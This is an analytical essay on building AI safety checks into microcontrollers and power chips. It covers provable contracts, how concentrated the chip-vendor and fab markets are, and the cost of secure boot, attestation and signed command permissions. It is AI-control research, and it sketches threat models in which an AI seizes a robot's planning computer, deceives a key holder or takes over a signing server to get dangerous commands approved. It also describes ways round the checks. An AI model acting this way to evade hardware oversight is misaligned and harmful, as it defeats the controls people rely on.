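# Could a few microcontroller vendors enforce AI safety checks in hardware?

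## Microcontrollers, power chips and the proposal to build safety checks into them

A microcontroller (MCU) is a small computer on one chip. It has a processor, memory and input/output circuits, and it runs a fixed control program inside a larger device such as a washing machine, a car's braking system or an infusion pump. A power chip switches, regulates or drives electrical power. The term covers everything from a bare transistor to a motor driver with its own logic. When software moves something in the physical world, the command almost always passes through both kinds of chip.

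Some AI safety researchers want dangerous machines to act only after a small piece of trusted hardware has checked a permission or a mathematical proof. Microcontrollers and power chips seem like a good place for that check because they are the last electronics before the motor or valve. Governments have strong control over the most advanced AI chips, which only a few factories can make, but they could not enforce the check by controlling factories, because hundreds can make chips of the microcontroller's generation. Far fewer companies design and sell microcontrollers, and five of them earn about 80% of worldwide microcontroller revenue. It is unclear whether controlling those five would be enough to enforce the check.

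### From a command to a moving motor

When a robot arm has to lift a part off a conveyor, a planning program decides where the gripper should go and works out the angle each joint must reach at each moment. It sends those angles as numbers over a cable, perhaps a thousand times a second, to a microcontroller near the joint. The program has no other way to affect the motor.

The microcontroller turns the numbers into signals. It reads one sensor for the joint's angle and others for the current in the motor's windings, compares these with the target, and computes how hard the motor should push. Its output is a train of on/off pulses, typically tens of thousands per second. The longer each pulse lasts relative to the gap after it, the higher the average voltage the motor receives (engineers call this pulse-width modulation). The pulses leave the chip at around three volts and a few thousandths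 of an amp, far too weak to turn the motor.

The microcontroller's pulses are too weak to switch large transistors quickly, so they go to a gate driver, a power chip that strengthens them. Many gate drivers contain some protective logic. For example, they block any command that would switch on both transistors of a pair at once and short the supply, and they shut down when the current is too high. The last step is the power transistors, which only connect the motor's windings to the supply and disconnect them. A common three-phase motor has six of these transistors. The chain is much the same for a pump, except that the target is a flow rate or a pressure instead of an angle.

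A check's position along this chain affects both what it can inspect and how easily someone can bypass it. The microcontroller is the last part that handles the command in terms a rule could use, such as an angle, a speed or a dose. Parts further down receive only pulses, and a bare transistor has no logic to check anything. However, someone with a soldering iron can cut the microcontroller's output and feed the gate driver from a different chip. A check in the gate driver would be harder to bypass, but it would have much less information to use.

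### Vendors, fabs and mature nodes

A vendor designs a chip and sells it under its own name. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Some vendors own fabs. Renesas is among the five largest fab operators in Japan, and STMicroelectronics has plants in Singapore, France and Italy, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which uses data to September 2025. Other vendors, such as China's GigaDevice, are "fabless", meaning they own no fabs and send their designs to a foundry, which is a fab that makes chips for other firms. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts fabless firms' share of world chip revenue at 47% in 2025. Many vendors do both, making some of their own chips and buying the rest.

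A rule that binds a vendor covers every chip sold under the vendor's name, whichever fab made it. Binding a foundry instead would cover many vendors' designs at once, but the foundry did not design those circuits and has no particular reason to know what they do.

Fabs differ by process node, the set of design rules and manufacturing techniques used to make a chip. The industry labels nodes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Mature nodes are those of 28 nanometres or larger, the threshold in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025). The OECD, however, counts logic chips from 20 nanometres up as mature, and Chinese policy treats 28 nanometres as advanced.

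Most microcontrollers are made on processes between 22 and 90 nanometres, most power-management chips on processes between 90 and 180, and many single power transistors on even older ones. Older processes still suit power parts, because shrinking a transistor does little for a part that must carry twenty amps. Chips made on older processes, known as mature nodes, accounted for 88% of all chips sold in 2023 by number and 40% by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

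### Provable contracts

The most ambitious proposal to put safety checks in hardware is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They assume that some future AI systems will be adversaries, whether acting on their own or used by malicious people, and that these systems will be better than any human at breaking into things. They therefore rely on mathematical proof, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

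The scheme works because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be very hard. Checking a given string only means going through it step by step. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore write the program and the proof, while a small, simple, trusted device checks the proof with a verifier that the AI is never allowed to write.

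The proposal uses four terms. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's work in the 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. *Provably compliant hardware* is hardware that provably meets a specification. The proposal's examples include a lock that opens only for the right key and an aircraft that cannot fly into buildings. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it meets a formal rule. A *provable meta-contract* governs how people may create or change other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure for updates.

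In this scheme, the "proof" that a provable contract checks may be a full mathematical proof, a cryptographic signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This flexibility is important for small chips because verifying that an authorised party signed a command takes far less computation than verifying a theorem about where a robot arm will be in two seconds.

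The paper's example is a bioterrorist attack that fails at every stage. The DNA synthesiser does not run without a proof of safety, and the drones that would spread the virus do not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro say the checks would have to be everywhere for this to work. They call for a global industry standard for provably compliant hardware and a law requiring all providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that it runs only code carrying a proof of compliance. They compare this with drug approval, except that the hardware itself would enforce the requirement.

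Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that safety requires mathematical proof, and they base this on Gödel's completeness theorem. They reason that if a safety property of a finite system has no proof, then some way of violating it must exist, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This argument is about a formal model, but in a real motor bearings wear and sensors drift, and a proof accounts for these changes only as well as the model does. Tegmark and Omohundro list a formal framework for physical hardware, and another for trustworthy sensors, among their open problems.

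Nobody knows how to write "do not harm people" as a formula over motor currents, though "keep the joint below a set speed while the safety gate is open" is easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro answer this objection in roughly these terms, arguing that easily specified properties are already worth proving. I think they are right, but a motor chip that checks only such properties can't rule out all harm, because an arm that obeys every limit on speed and force can still open the wrong valve.

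In 2025, Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* restated the idea as a replacement for liability law, which he expects to fail against AI systems that can hide their origin. The contract is now explicitly a gatekeeper between an AI system and whatever it acts on. The AI proposes an action with a proof that the action meets the contract's terms. The contract checks the proof and "executes the action if and only if its proof is verified."

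The "only if" in that condition means that nothing happens without a valid proof, and the "if" means that anything with a valid proof does happen. For a brake or an infusion pump, the "if" may matter more, because a checking chip that wrongly blocks a command can kill someone too. Tegmark and Omohundro raise a related worry that an attacker could deliberately trigger hardware that disables itself when it detects tampering.

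Omohundro's essay also notes that hardware costs much more to change than software, and that a device is much harder to secure once an adversary physically holds it. Both points complicate the case for putting safety checks in small chips. Data centres have guards and fences, but anyone who buys a drone has physical possession of its microcontroller.

Other designs avoid this by putting the check in the AI chip. In *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, published by the American think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to verify claims about how people use the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip, each of which stops essential operations unless it receives an up-to-date authorisation. These checks govern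 computation and do not monitor what a motor does, but they have a large advantage because very few factories can make the chips.

### Why control over fabs works only at the leading edge

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever governs them can set conditions for everyone downstream. A stage is a chokepoint when it has few suppliers, buyers have no close substitute, and some government can impose rules on the suppliers.

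Leading-edge fabs meet all three conditions. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of 2-nanometre chips. They depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Other fabs cannot replace leading-edge ones, because a plant built for analogue or power chips cannot produce advanced logic, the OECD finds. The suppliers are also in places where the United States and its allies have influence. China still lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, places the country's remaining gap in lithography, high-end measurement tools and the leading edge.

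The OECD's capacity data show the opposite pattern at mature nodes. Capacity is in millions of 8-inch-equivalent wafers per month.

| | Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Mature logic (20 nm and above) | Power chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs able to make them | 48 | 244 | 475 |
| Largest location | Taiwan, 1.55 | China, 4.23 | China, 6.28 |
| Second | United States, 0.84 | Taiwan, 2.48 | Taiwan, 2.42 |
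| Third | China, 0.39 | Japan, 1.24 | Japan, 1.60 |

The figures are rough, because a fab that can make several types of chip counts in full under each, and the OECD could not assign 375 fabs to any type. But no plausible correction would reduce 244 fabs to a handful. China has more capacity than Taiwan and Japan combined in both mature logic and power chips. Even within China there is no small group to deal with, since the five largest operators hold less than half of the capacity.

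Substitution is also easier. About three-quarters of the fabs that make mature logic can also make other kinds of chip, so they can change their product mix as demand shifts. A new design typically takes nearly a year to reach mass production, and customers must first qualify the new foundry, but some are already moving. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to cut its mature capacity on 12-inch wafers over one to three years, that its customers are looking for capacity elsewhere, and that buyers of some chip types have been turning to Chinese foundries since late 2025. Capacity was tight in November 2026, according to TrendForce's *Wafer Fabrication / Foundry* bulletin, so a newcomer would have to wait for capacity and pay more, but I would not base a safety regime on that delay.

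Of the governments able to bind the suppliers, China's has the most mature-node chip capacity within its borders. The Congressional Research Service, citing TrendForce, puts China's share of world mature-node production at 34% in 2024 and says it could pass 38% by 2030 or sooner. TrendForce finds that Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the expansion in mature-node capacity on 12-inch wafers. The OECD counts 0.81 million wafers a month of mature-logic capacity planned or under construction in China, compared with 0.27 million in Japan and Germany combined.

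The United States can influence Chinese fabs mostly through tariffs. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China's targeting of the chip industry burdens American commerce, and imposed a new duty on Chinese chips, including power transistors and controllers. The new duty is zero until June 2027 and comes on top of an existing 50% duty. A duty on goods that merely contain Chinese chips is so far only an option that the Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could consider. Tariffs can change the price of Chinese chips at the American border, but they don't let the US government decide which circuits Chinese fabs print.

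### The vendor argument in five claims

If governments cannot set conditions through the fabs, they might set them through the vendors. Nobody appears to have argued this case from start to finish, so it has to be reconstructed from parts that different people hold. It needs five claims:

1. A few firms supply most of the world's microcontrollers and power chips.
2. A useful check fits in such a chip.
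3. Those firms control what their chips contain.
4. Someone can bring them to add the check.
5. Buyers cannot get round it.

The first is a matter for market analysts, and the figure of 80% for five vendors is its main support. It covers microcontrollers only.

Tegmark and Omohundro make the general claim that inexpensive and very reliable hardware can check proofs, but they do not have a particular chip in mind. The more detailed designs for permission checks are for AI chips, which sell for thousands of dollars and have room to spare, while a microcontroller may sell for one dollar.

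*Provably safe systems* gives a reason for doubt about the third. It describes an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A vendor that sends its designs to a foundry has to trust that the chips it gets back match them.

Tegmark and Omohundro are the clearest advocates of the fourth claim. They want a legal duty on hardware providers, but the duty they propose applies to "sufficiently powerful" hardware, and their early priorities are nuclear weapons, biohazard laboratories, and AI chips, along with the factories and supply chains that produce them. A microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory is not powerful in any ordinary sense, but it matters because of the equipment it controls. A duty that covered microcontrollers would have to depend on that equipment, and nobody in this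 literature has drafted one.

I have found no one who defends the fifth claim. Tegmark and Omohundro do not need it, because they ask for a global standard, and if the standard were truly global, buyers could not go elsewhere. The vendor argument is meant for a world without such a standard. In that world, the first claim supports the fifth less than it seems to, because the market shares come from a time when no chip carried a check that buyers might want to avoid. Once some chips do, an outside vendor can sell chips without the check, and it can get them made because mature fabs are too widespread to control.

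## How concentrated the microcontroller and power chip markets are

The first claim in the vendor argument is that a few firms supply most of the world's microcontrollers and power chips. The usual evidence for microcontrollers comes from Omdia, a market research firm. Omdia estimates that world microcontroller revenue was about $22.1 billion in 2025 and that Infineon had 23.2% of it, according to heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*. NXP, Renesas, STMicroelectronics and Microchip follow in that order, and the five together have around 80%. A slide in Infineon's *Second Quarter FY 2026 Quarterly Update* (2026) lists Omdia's share for each company, and these add up to 78.7%.

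| Vendor | Headquarters | Share of world microcontroller revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Germany | 23.2% |
| NXP | Netherlands | 19.4% |
| Renesas | Japan | 15.6% |
| STMicroelectronics | Switzerland | 13.0% |
| Microchip | United States | 7.5% |

Market shares drop quickly below these firms. The Chinese vendor GigaDevice came seventh in Omdia's 2025 ranking for 32-bit general-purpose microcontrollers, with about 1.7% of the market, according to GigaDevice's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). Dozens of other firms are even smaller.

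### Why another estimate is ten points lower

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan puts the top five's share of world revenue at only around 70%. The figure comes from its *Industry Overview*, a chapter of the document that the Chinese vendor China Micro Semicon (Cmsemicon) prepared for a share listing in Hong Kong. It is rounded and not broken down by firm.

Some of the gap may come from the year, since Frost & Sullivan's market data are for 2024. Analysts also disagree about what counts as a microcontroller. For example, Infineon (2025) lists security microcontrollers, the chips that hold keys and prove identity in bank cards and passports, among its microcontroller families, while the Omdia ranking that GigaDevice cites leaves out makers of smart card chips. Controllers with a built-in radio are also borderline, because an analyst could equally well call them systems-on-chip, a category that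 includes phone processors.

Market shares also depend on how many small vendors are counted. The research firm TechInsights restated its 2024 market share figures for automotive chips after adding small and emerging vendors to its ranking, according to a footnote in Infineon's press release *Infineon further extends its global leadership in the automotive semiconductor market*.

However, small Chinese vendors missing from Omdia's count can't be the whole explanation, because including them would make Frost & Sullivan's total larger than Omdia's. Frost & Sullivan's 2024 total is smaller, at RMB 140.3 billion ($19.7 billion at the document's exchange rate) compared with Omdia's $22.4 billion. A 70% share of Frost & Sullivan's total is $13.8 billion, while Omdia's top five earned about $17.5 billion in 2025, when the market was almost the same size. Frost & Sullivan must therefore be leaving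 out some of the large firms' products that Omdia includes, possibly including secure chips.

Other analysts' estimates are closer to Omdia's. Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) gives the top six vendors more than 80%. For the top five to have only 70% of Yole's total, the sixth would need more than 10%, but Omdia gives even the fifth only 7.5%. I would use 80% as the main estimate and 70% as a low case.

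### How mergers produced the five

The five firms reached this size partly by merging with or buying competitors. Renesas combines the former chip divisions of Hitachi, NEC and Mitsubishi. NXP bought Freescale, once part of Motorola, in 2015, and Microchip bought Atmel in 2016. Infineon entered the top five only after buying Cypress for $9.3 billion in 2020.

The five largest microcontroller vendors' share of world sales rose from 72.2% in 2016 to 82.1% in 2021, according to IC Insights figures in Design & Reuse's *The Five Biggest MCU Suppliers Accounted for 82% of 2021 Sales* (2022). IC Insights, another research firm, attributes the rise to acquisitions and mergers. Omdia's lower figure of 78.7% for 2025 doesn't show a decline, because the two firms count differently.

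Renesas, a merged firm, still saw its market share fall from 33.1% in 2011 to 17.0% in 2021. The ranking of the top five vendors also changes often. Microchip was second in 2021 and is now fifth, while Infineon has risen from fifth to first. STMicroelectronics led in 2023 and dropped to fourth a year later, according to Yole Group's *Microcontroller Market Monitor* (2025).

Yole attributes that drop to customers using up their stocks instead of ordering, which hit general-purpose microcontrollers hardest. By Omdia's figures, world microcontroller revenue fell from $28.0 billion in 2023 to $22.4 billion in 2024. Infineon's share rose from 17.8% to 21.3% over the same period because its competitors' revenue fell faster. Those numbers imply that its own microcontroller revenue slipped from about $5.0 billion to $4.8 billion. These swings matter little to a government that wants to bind all five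 firms, since the same five have stayed at the top throughout.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities' standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000.

The five microcontroller leaders contribute

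23.2² + 19.4² + 15.6² + 13.0² + 7.5² ≈ 1,383.

The remaining firms share 21.3% of the market. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. None can be larger than Microchip, which has 7.5%, so they add at most 152 points, with two firms at 7.5% and one at 6.3%. The index is therefore between 1,383 and 1,535, roughly the value for a market of seven equal firms. Using only Infineon's 23.2% and a rounded 80% for the top five would widen the range to about 1,345 to 1,775.

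The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so the microcontroller market is below the threshold on either calculation. If Frost & Sullivan's 70% figure is right, and each leader's share shrinks in proportion, the index drops to between about 1,095 and 1,285. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department decided in February 2025 to keep the guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post, and they continue to shape merger review, according to Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

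The same guidelines make mergers unlikely to concentrate the market much further. US authorities presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares, so merging Infineon and NXP would add 2 × 23.2 × 19.4, or about 900 points.

The HHI is an imperfect guide to whether a market is a chokepoint. Authorities use it to judge whether firms could raise prices, but a government that wants a safety check in every chip needs to know how many firms it must bind and how much of the supply comes from other firms. Because the HHI squares each firm's share, it gives small vendors little weight. Vendors outside the top five earn more than a fifth of microcontroller revenue but contribute at most a tenth of the index. By contrast, ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so binding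 that one firm would cover the entire supply.

### Revenue and units

These shares all measure revenue, but a safety check has to be in individual chips. A vendor of very cheap chips can have a tiny share of revenue and still supply a large number of devices.

Cmsemicon has an extreme gap between its unit share and its revenue share. In 2024 it sold 12.6% of the microcontrollers in China (third place) but earned only 1.2% of the revenue (eighth place), so its average chip cost about a tenth of the market average. Frost & Sullivan put that price at RMB 0.37, or about five US cents, down from RMB 0.61 in 2022. Many global suppliers average around $0.60. Cmsemicon sells mostly to makers of consumer electronics and household devices, who want low prices and need little computing power.

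In China, the five big firms' share of microcontrollers sold in 2024 was at most eight percentage points below their share of revenue, a smaller gap than Cmsemicon's figures might suggest. The listing document doesn't name competitors, but their headquarters and stock exchanges identify them. The five firms had 54.6% of Chinese microcontroller revenue, a much lower share than they had worldwide. By number of chips, Infineon had 14.5%, Renesas 14.1%, NXP 10.1% and STMicroelectronics 8.3%, for a total of 47.0%. Microchip was not among the top five by number, so it had at most 8.3%. The five firms together therefore sold between 47% and about 55% of the chips.

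Some vendors outside the five sell chips for five cents, but others, such as Texas Instruments, sell chips for cars and industrial equipment at much higher prices.

World unit shares depend on the same price gap. Suppose the outsiders earn a fraction *s* of revenue and their average price is *r* times the leaders' average price. Their share of units is then

(*s*/*r*) / (*s*/*r* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* at 21.3%, outsiders would sell 35% of all microcontrollers if they charged half as much as the leaders, and 52% if they charged a quarter as much. The Chinese figures imply that *r* is between roughly 0.74 and 1.03, which would give outsiders 21% to 27% of world units. I would not rely heavily on that range, because some totals in the listing document do not add up and the mix of outsiders may be different outside China.

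Even a small percentage of the market is a large number of chips. According to IC Insights, vendors shipped 31.2 billion microcontrollers in 2021, at an average price of about 65 cents. A fifth of that is more than six billion chips a year.

### Cars, factories and household devices

Worldwide totals also combine markets with very different suppliers. Frost & Sullivan divides 2024 microcontroller revenue into consumer electronics (27%), industrial control (27%), cars (25%), household appliances (14%) and "emerging industries", which include robots, drones and AI running on small devices (4%). The rest comes from uses such as medical electronics and network equipment.

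The automotive segment is by far the most concentrated of those with published shares. Infineon had 36.0% of automotive microcontroller revenue in 2025, up 3.9 percentage points in a year, according to its own release, which cites TechInsights. Renesas had 22.0% and NXP 19.5%, so three firms together have 77.5% of this segment, nearly as much as five have of the whole market. Texas Instruments (7.5%) and STMicroelectronics (7.0%) come next.

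The concentration is specific to microcontrollers. Across all automotive chips, the top five suppliers had only 47% of the market in 2024, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2025). Certification is one likely reason microcontrollers are more concentrated. A microcontroller for brakes or steering has to meet the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, and Frost & Sullivan say such certifications can take years to get. Customers also prefer suppliers whose chips have already worked in the field.

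Industrial control is harder to assess because the public figures do not break it down by vendor. Frost & Sullivan say only that international firms have a strong presence there. It is possible, though, to take cars out of the world total and see what remains. The five leaders have 84.5% of automotive microcontrollers if Microchip sells none, and 91.5% if it sells as many as STMicroelectronics. If cars make up a quarter of all microcontroller revenue and Microchip sells none there, the five have

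(78.7 − 0.25 × 84.5) / 0.75 ≈ 77%

of everything else. If cars make up 40% and Microchip has the higher share, the result is 70%. This calculation mixes analysts who define the market differently, so it is rough. But it does suggest that the five would still dominate if nobody counted cars.

Household and consumer devices look different, at least in China. Renesas leads there in microcontrollers for smart household devices with 17.6%, followed by Infineon with 12.7%, and the top five vendors together have just under half. Renesas also leads in consumer electronics, with 9.8%, and the top five together have 27.3%. Cmsemicon, a local vendor, ranks third in household devices and fifth in consumer electronics. Comparable shares elsewhere might well be higher, because local vendors are probably strongest in their home market.

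Yole's market data counts secure chips separately from high-reliability and general-purpose microcontrollers. Yole says Infineon held up well in 2024 because of its strong secure and high-reliability products. But secure chips include those in bank cards, which don't control motors, so Infineon's sales of them don't show who supplies controllers for pumps and robot arms. Market totals used to plan a check on physical machines should exclude secure chips, and these can't be removed from Omdia's headline shares.

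### Texas Instruments

A rule that covered only the five largest microcontroller vendors would miss Texas Instruments, the world's largest maker of analog chips. Analog chips handle continuous signals such as voltages and sensor readings, and they include many of the power-management parts and motor drivers used alongside microcontrollers.

Texas Instruments is also close behind the leading microcontroller vendors. It was sixth in IC Insights' 2021 ranking, and Yole describes it as a close competitor of Microchip. It ranks above STMicroelectronics in automotive microcontrollers and fifth in China's household segment, with a 6.1% share.

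Texas Instruments may soon become one of the world's top five microcontroller vendors. In February 2026 it agreed to buy Silicon Labs, an American vendor of wireless microcontrollers, for $7.5 billion. *Texas Instruments' $7.5 billion acquisition of Silicon Labs receives HSR clearance* (Eichelberger, 2026) reports that the US waiting period for the deal expired on 22 May without a challenge. Singapore's competition authority cleared the deal in August (CCS, 2026). Texas Instruments expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to the remaining approvals. Yole thinks the combined firm could then overtake Microchip. A law that named five companies would soon be out of date, so it would be better to set a sales threshold or cover every vendor.

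### Power chips

Vendors' market shares differ by type of power chip. The broadest ranking covers power discretes (single power transistors and diodes) and power modules (packages that combine several of them). Omdia put this market at $32.8 billion in 2024, larger than the whole microcontroller market. Infineon led with 17.4%, and the American firm onsemi was second with 8.5%. STMicroelectronics had 6.9%, Mitsubishi 4.6% and Fuji 3.9%.

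The next five firms had between 2.6% and 3.4% each, and two of them, Hangzhou Silan and BYD, are Chinese. The top ten together had only 55.5%. NXP, Renesas and Microchip are not in the top ten, so a government that had bound the five microcontroller vendors would control only two of the ten largest suppliers of power transistors.

The market for automotive power chips is more concentrated. It was worth about $13.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Power Semiconductor Vendor Share* (2026). Infineon had 24.2%, STMicroelectronics 15.1%, the German car-parts maker Bosch 12.3%, Texas Instruments 11.9% and onsemi 7.7%. The automotive figure seems to include power chips with more circuitry than a bare transistor, because Texas Instruments appears here but not in the top ten for discretes and modules.

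The market for bare transistors is less concentrated, but this may not matter much for the vendor argument, because a part without logic cannot check anything. The power chips that could hold a check are gate drivers and motor drivers, and neither ranking lists these separately from other parts. Texas Instruments and Infineon are both important suppliers of these drivers, but this does not show that a few firms supply most of the market.

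### Which markets meet the first claim

The table below gives the results of the same tests for each market. The market shares come from Infineon's presentation and Frost & Sullivan. The HHI ranges and the last column are calculated from those shares by the method above. The last column shows the smallest number of firms that could supply 80% of the market.

| Market (by revenue) | Top five | HHI | Fewest firms for 80% |
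|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive microcontrollers, world, 2025 | 92.0% | 2,266–2,316 | 4 |
| All microcontrollers, world, 2025 | 78.7% | 1,383–1,535 | 6 |
| Automotive power chips, world, 2025 | 71.2% | 1,166–1,376 | 7 |
| All microcontrollers, China, 2024 | 54.6% | 627–798 | 15 |
| Household microcontrollers, China, 2024 | 49.9% | 599–899 | 10 |
| Power discretes and modules, world, 2024 | 41.3% | 500–615 | 20 |
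| Consumer microcontrollers, China, 2024 | 27.3% | 193–344 | 31 |

The automotive microcontroller market clearly fits the claim. It is the only market in the table that scores above 1,800, and a government could reach more than three-quarters of supply by dealing with Infineon, Renesas and NXP. The world market for all microcontrollers also fits, in the ordinary sense that six firms earn most of the revenue, but it is less concentrated than "five firms have 80%" suggests. Automotive power chips are a borderline case.

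The claim does not hold for power transistors or consumer microcontrollers in China. Covering 80% of either market would require binding at least twenty firms, many of them small and some under Chinese jurisdiction. The claim also fails for China's microcontroller market as a whole, even though the same five vendors lead it, because so much of the remaining revenue belongs to firms with shares of about 1% or less.

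The claim is untested for robots and drones, which are among the machines that worry AI safety researchers most. Frost & Sullivan include them in the smallest named segment, which had about RMB 6 billion of world revenue in 2024, and do not rank its vendors. The segment also grew fastest, at 11.6% a year from 2020 to 2024. A drone maker could buy an automotive-grade controller from Infineon or a cheap general-purpose one from a much lower-ranked vendor, and the world market shares do not show which it chooses.

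## What a checking circuit in a small chip could do, and what it would cost

The vendor argument depends on a second claim, that a useful safety check can fit inside a machine's controller. "Check" can mean anything from a start-up test of the chip's program to the verification of a mathematical proof. Signature checks fit in all but the cheapest microcontrollers, and vendors already sell most of the parts needed, but proof verification is harder to fit. Neither is fast enough to run on every motor adjustment, so a practical design would check a permission occasionally and enforce simple numerical limits in between.

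### Secure boot

Secure boot checks at start-up that the program in a chip carries a valid signature. The device maker runs the program through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the program, and then signs the fingerprint with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the power comes on, a small permanent program computes the fingerprint again, tests the signature against it, and starts the main program only if they match.

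Checking a signed 250 KB program takes about a tenth of a second on a fairly fast microcontroller. STMicroelectronics' *STM32G4 Series* gives timings for a 170 MHz chip running the company's own cryptographic software. Verifying a signature on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, takes 38 to 45 milliseconds and needs 13 to 15 KB of program memory and at most about 2 KB of working memory. The hash function processes about 3.4 MB a second, so hashing the program adds 73 milliseconds.

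On a slower chip running at 32 MHz, the same P-256 check takes 422 to 481 milliseconds, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32L1 Series*, and hashing 250 KB would take another 384 milliseconds. LMS, a signature scheme that uses only hash functions, cuts the signature check to about 38 milliseconds on that chip. However, an LMS key with the settings used for that figure can sign only 1,024 messages, which is plenty for firmware releases but far too few for individual commands.

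Vendors already offer secure boot. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to security for STM32 microcontrollers* refers customers to one package for secure boot and firmware updates and another for installing firmware securely. Some chips also have a dedicated circuit for public-key arithmetic, such as the one described in *Public key accelerator (PKA)*. STMicroelectronics argues in *STM32 Public Key Accelerator* that software alone can be too slow for real-time applications, and Microchip's *Software ECDSA Verification* calls checking signatures in software "an unrealistic solution for most systems". Both firms sell security hardware, so they have a reason to say this. STMicroelectronics' own figures suggest that software is often good enough for a check that runs once at start-up.

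Secure boot stops an attacker, human or AI, from replacing the program, but it doesn't check the commands the program receives. An AI system that has taken over a robot's planning computer can therefore send the microcontroller bad joint angles without changing its program.

### Attestation

Attestation lets another machine find out what program a chip is running. The other machine sends a random number, which the chip combines with its own identity and the fingerprint of its program. The chip signs this combination with a private key that exists only in that chip and returns the signed result. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and a certificate from the vendor shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

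Signing is faster than verifying on these chips. It takes 17 to 18 milliseconds at 170 MHz and about 200 milliseconds at 32 MHz, and needs a similar amount of memory to secure boot. The main added difficulty is secrecy. Secure boot uses only a public key, which anyone may read, but attestation needs a different secret in every chip. The vendor has to install that secret during production and protect it from whoever later owns the device.

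Some chips with a signature circuit lack hardware to protect such a secret. The circuit described in STMicroelectronics' manual can sign as well as verify, and it has defences against attackers who measure the chip while it handles a secret. The circuit in the cheaper STM32U375 can only verify, according to *STM32U375 PKA peripheral* (KDJEM.1, 2026), a moderator's answer on the company's forum. That chip would have to sign in software, without the circuit's protection.

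Attestation is common in laptops and payment systems, and Arm's security framework for microcontrollers includes a standard version. Because attestation only produces a report, something else must act on that report to prevent harm. For example, a robot's power supply could stay off until every joint controller has sent a valid report, or an inspector could use attestation to find machines whose owners have removed a check.

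### Single-use permission for a command

A signed permission for each command comes closest to the provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The chip sends a fresh random number. An authority then signs a message containing that number, the chip's identity, the command and an expiry time. The chip verifies the signature, checks that the number and identity are its own, carries out the command, and deletes the number so that the same message cannot work twice.

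If the chip cannot send messages, it can keep a counter instead and accept only permissions numbered higher than the last one. The counter has to survive a power cut, so the chip must write it to flash memory, which wears out after a limited number of writes. A random number can stay in ordinary working memory, which avoids this wear, because a power cut that erases the number also cancels the permission.

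The signature check takes the most time. P-256 takes 38 to 45 milliseconds on the 170 MHz chip, but the older RSA method, with 3,072-bit keys, takes only 22 milliseconds and uses about half as much program memory. RSA is slow at signing (0.7 to 1.1 seconds on the same chip using its faster method), but this hardly matters because the authority can sign on a much bigger computer.

Checking permissions with a shared secret key is far faster. The authority and the chip both hold the key, and the authority uses it to compute a short code that the chip recomputes and compares. With the AES cipher, encrypting a 32-byte message takes 41 to 52 microseconds at 170 MHz, nearly a thousand times less than a P-256 check. But anyone who extracts the key from a chip can forge permissions for it and for every other chip with the same key. Car makers accept this risk for messages between controllers in one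 vehicle. The industry standard, AUTOSAR's Secure Onboard Communication, adds an authentication code and a freshness value to each protected message.

Either way, a valid permission shows only that it was signed with the right key. If an AI system has deceived the person who holds the key, or has taken over the computer that signs, the chip will run a dangerous command because the signature is valid.

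### Proofs about programs

Proof-carrying code would let a chip run programs from untrusted authors, but the chip would have to store a safety rule and a proof checker. *Bytecode verification on Java smart cards* (Leroy, 2002) showed that a chip with 1 to 2 KB of working memory can do something close to this. Java smart cards can download small programs, called applets, after the cards have been issued. A malicious applet might treat an ordinary number as a memory reference and use it to read another application's keys. A bytecode verifier prevents this by checking the applet's instructions before they run, tracking the type of each value (such as number or reference) instead of the value itself.

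Branches make this hard on a small chip. When two paths through a program meet, the types on both paths have to agree, so the standard algorithm stores a record for every meeting point. If a section of program uses at most *S* places on the stack (a temporary store for values) and *N* registers, and has *B* meeting points, the records take

(3*S* + 3*N* + 3) × *B* bytes.

With *S* = 5, *N* = 15 and *B* = 50, which Leroy considers moderately complex, that is more than 3,000 bytes. A typical card in 2001 did not have that much working memory in total.

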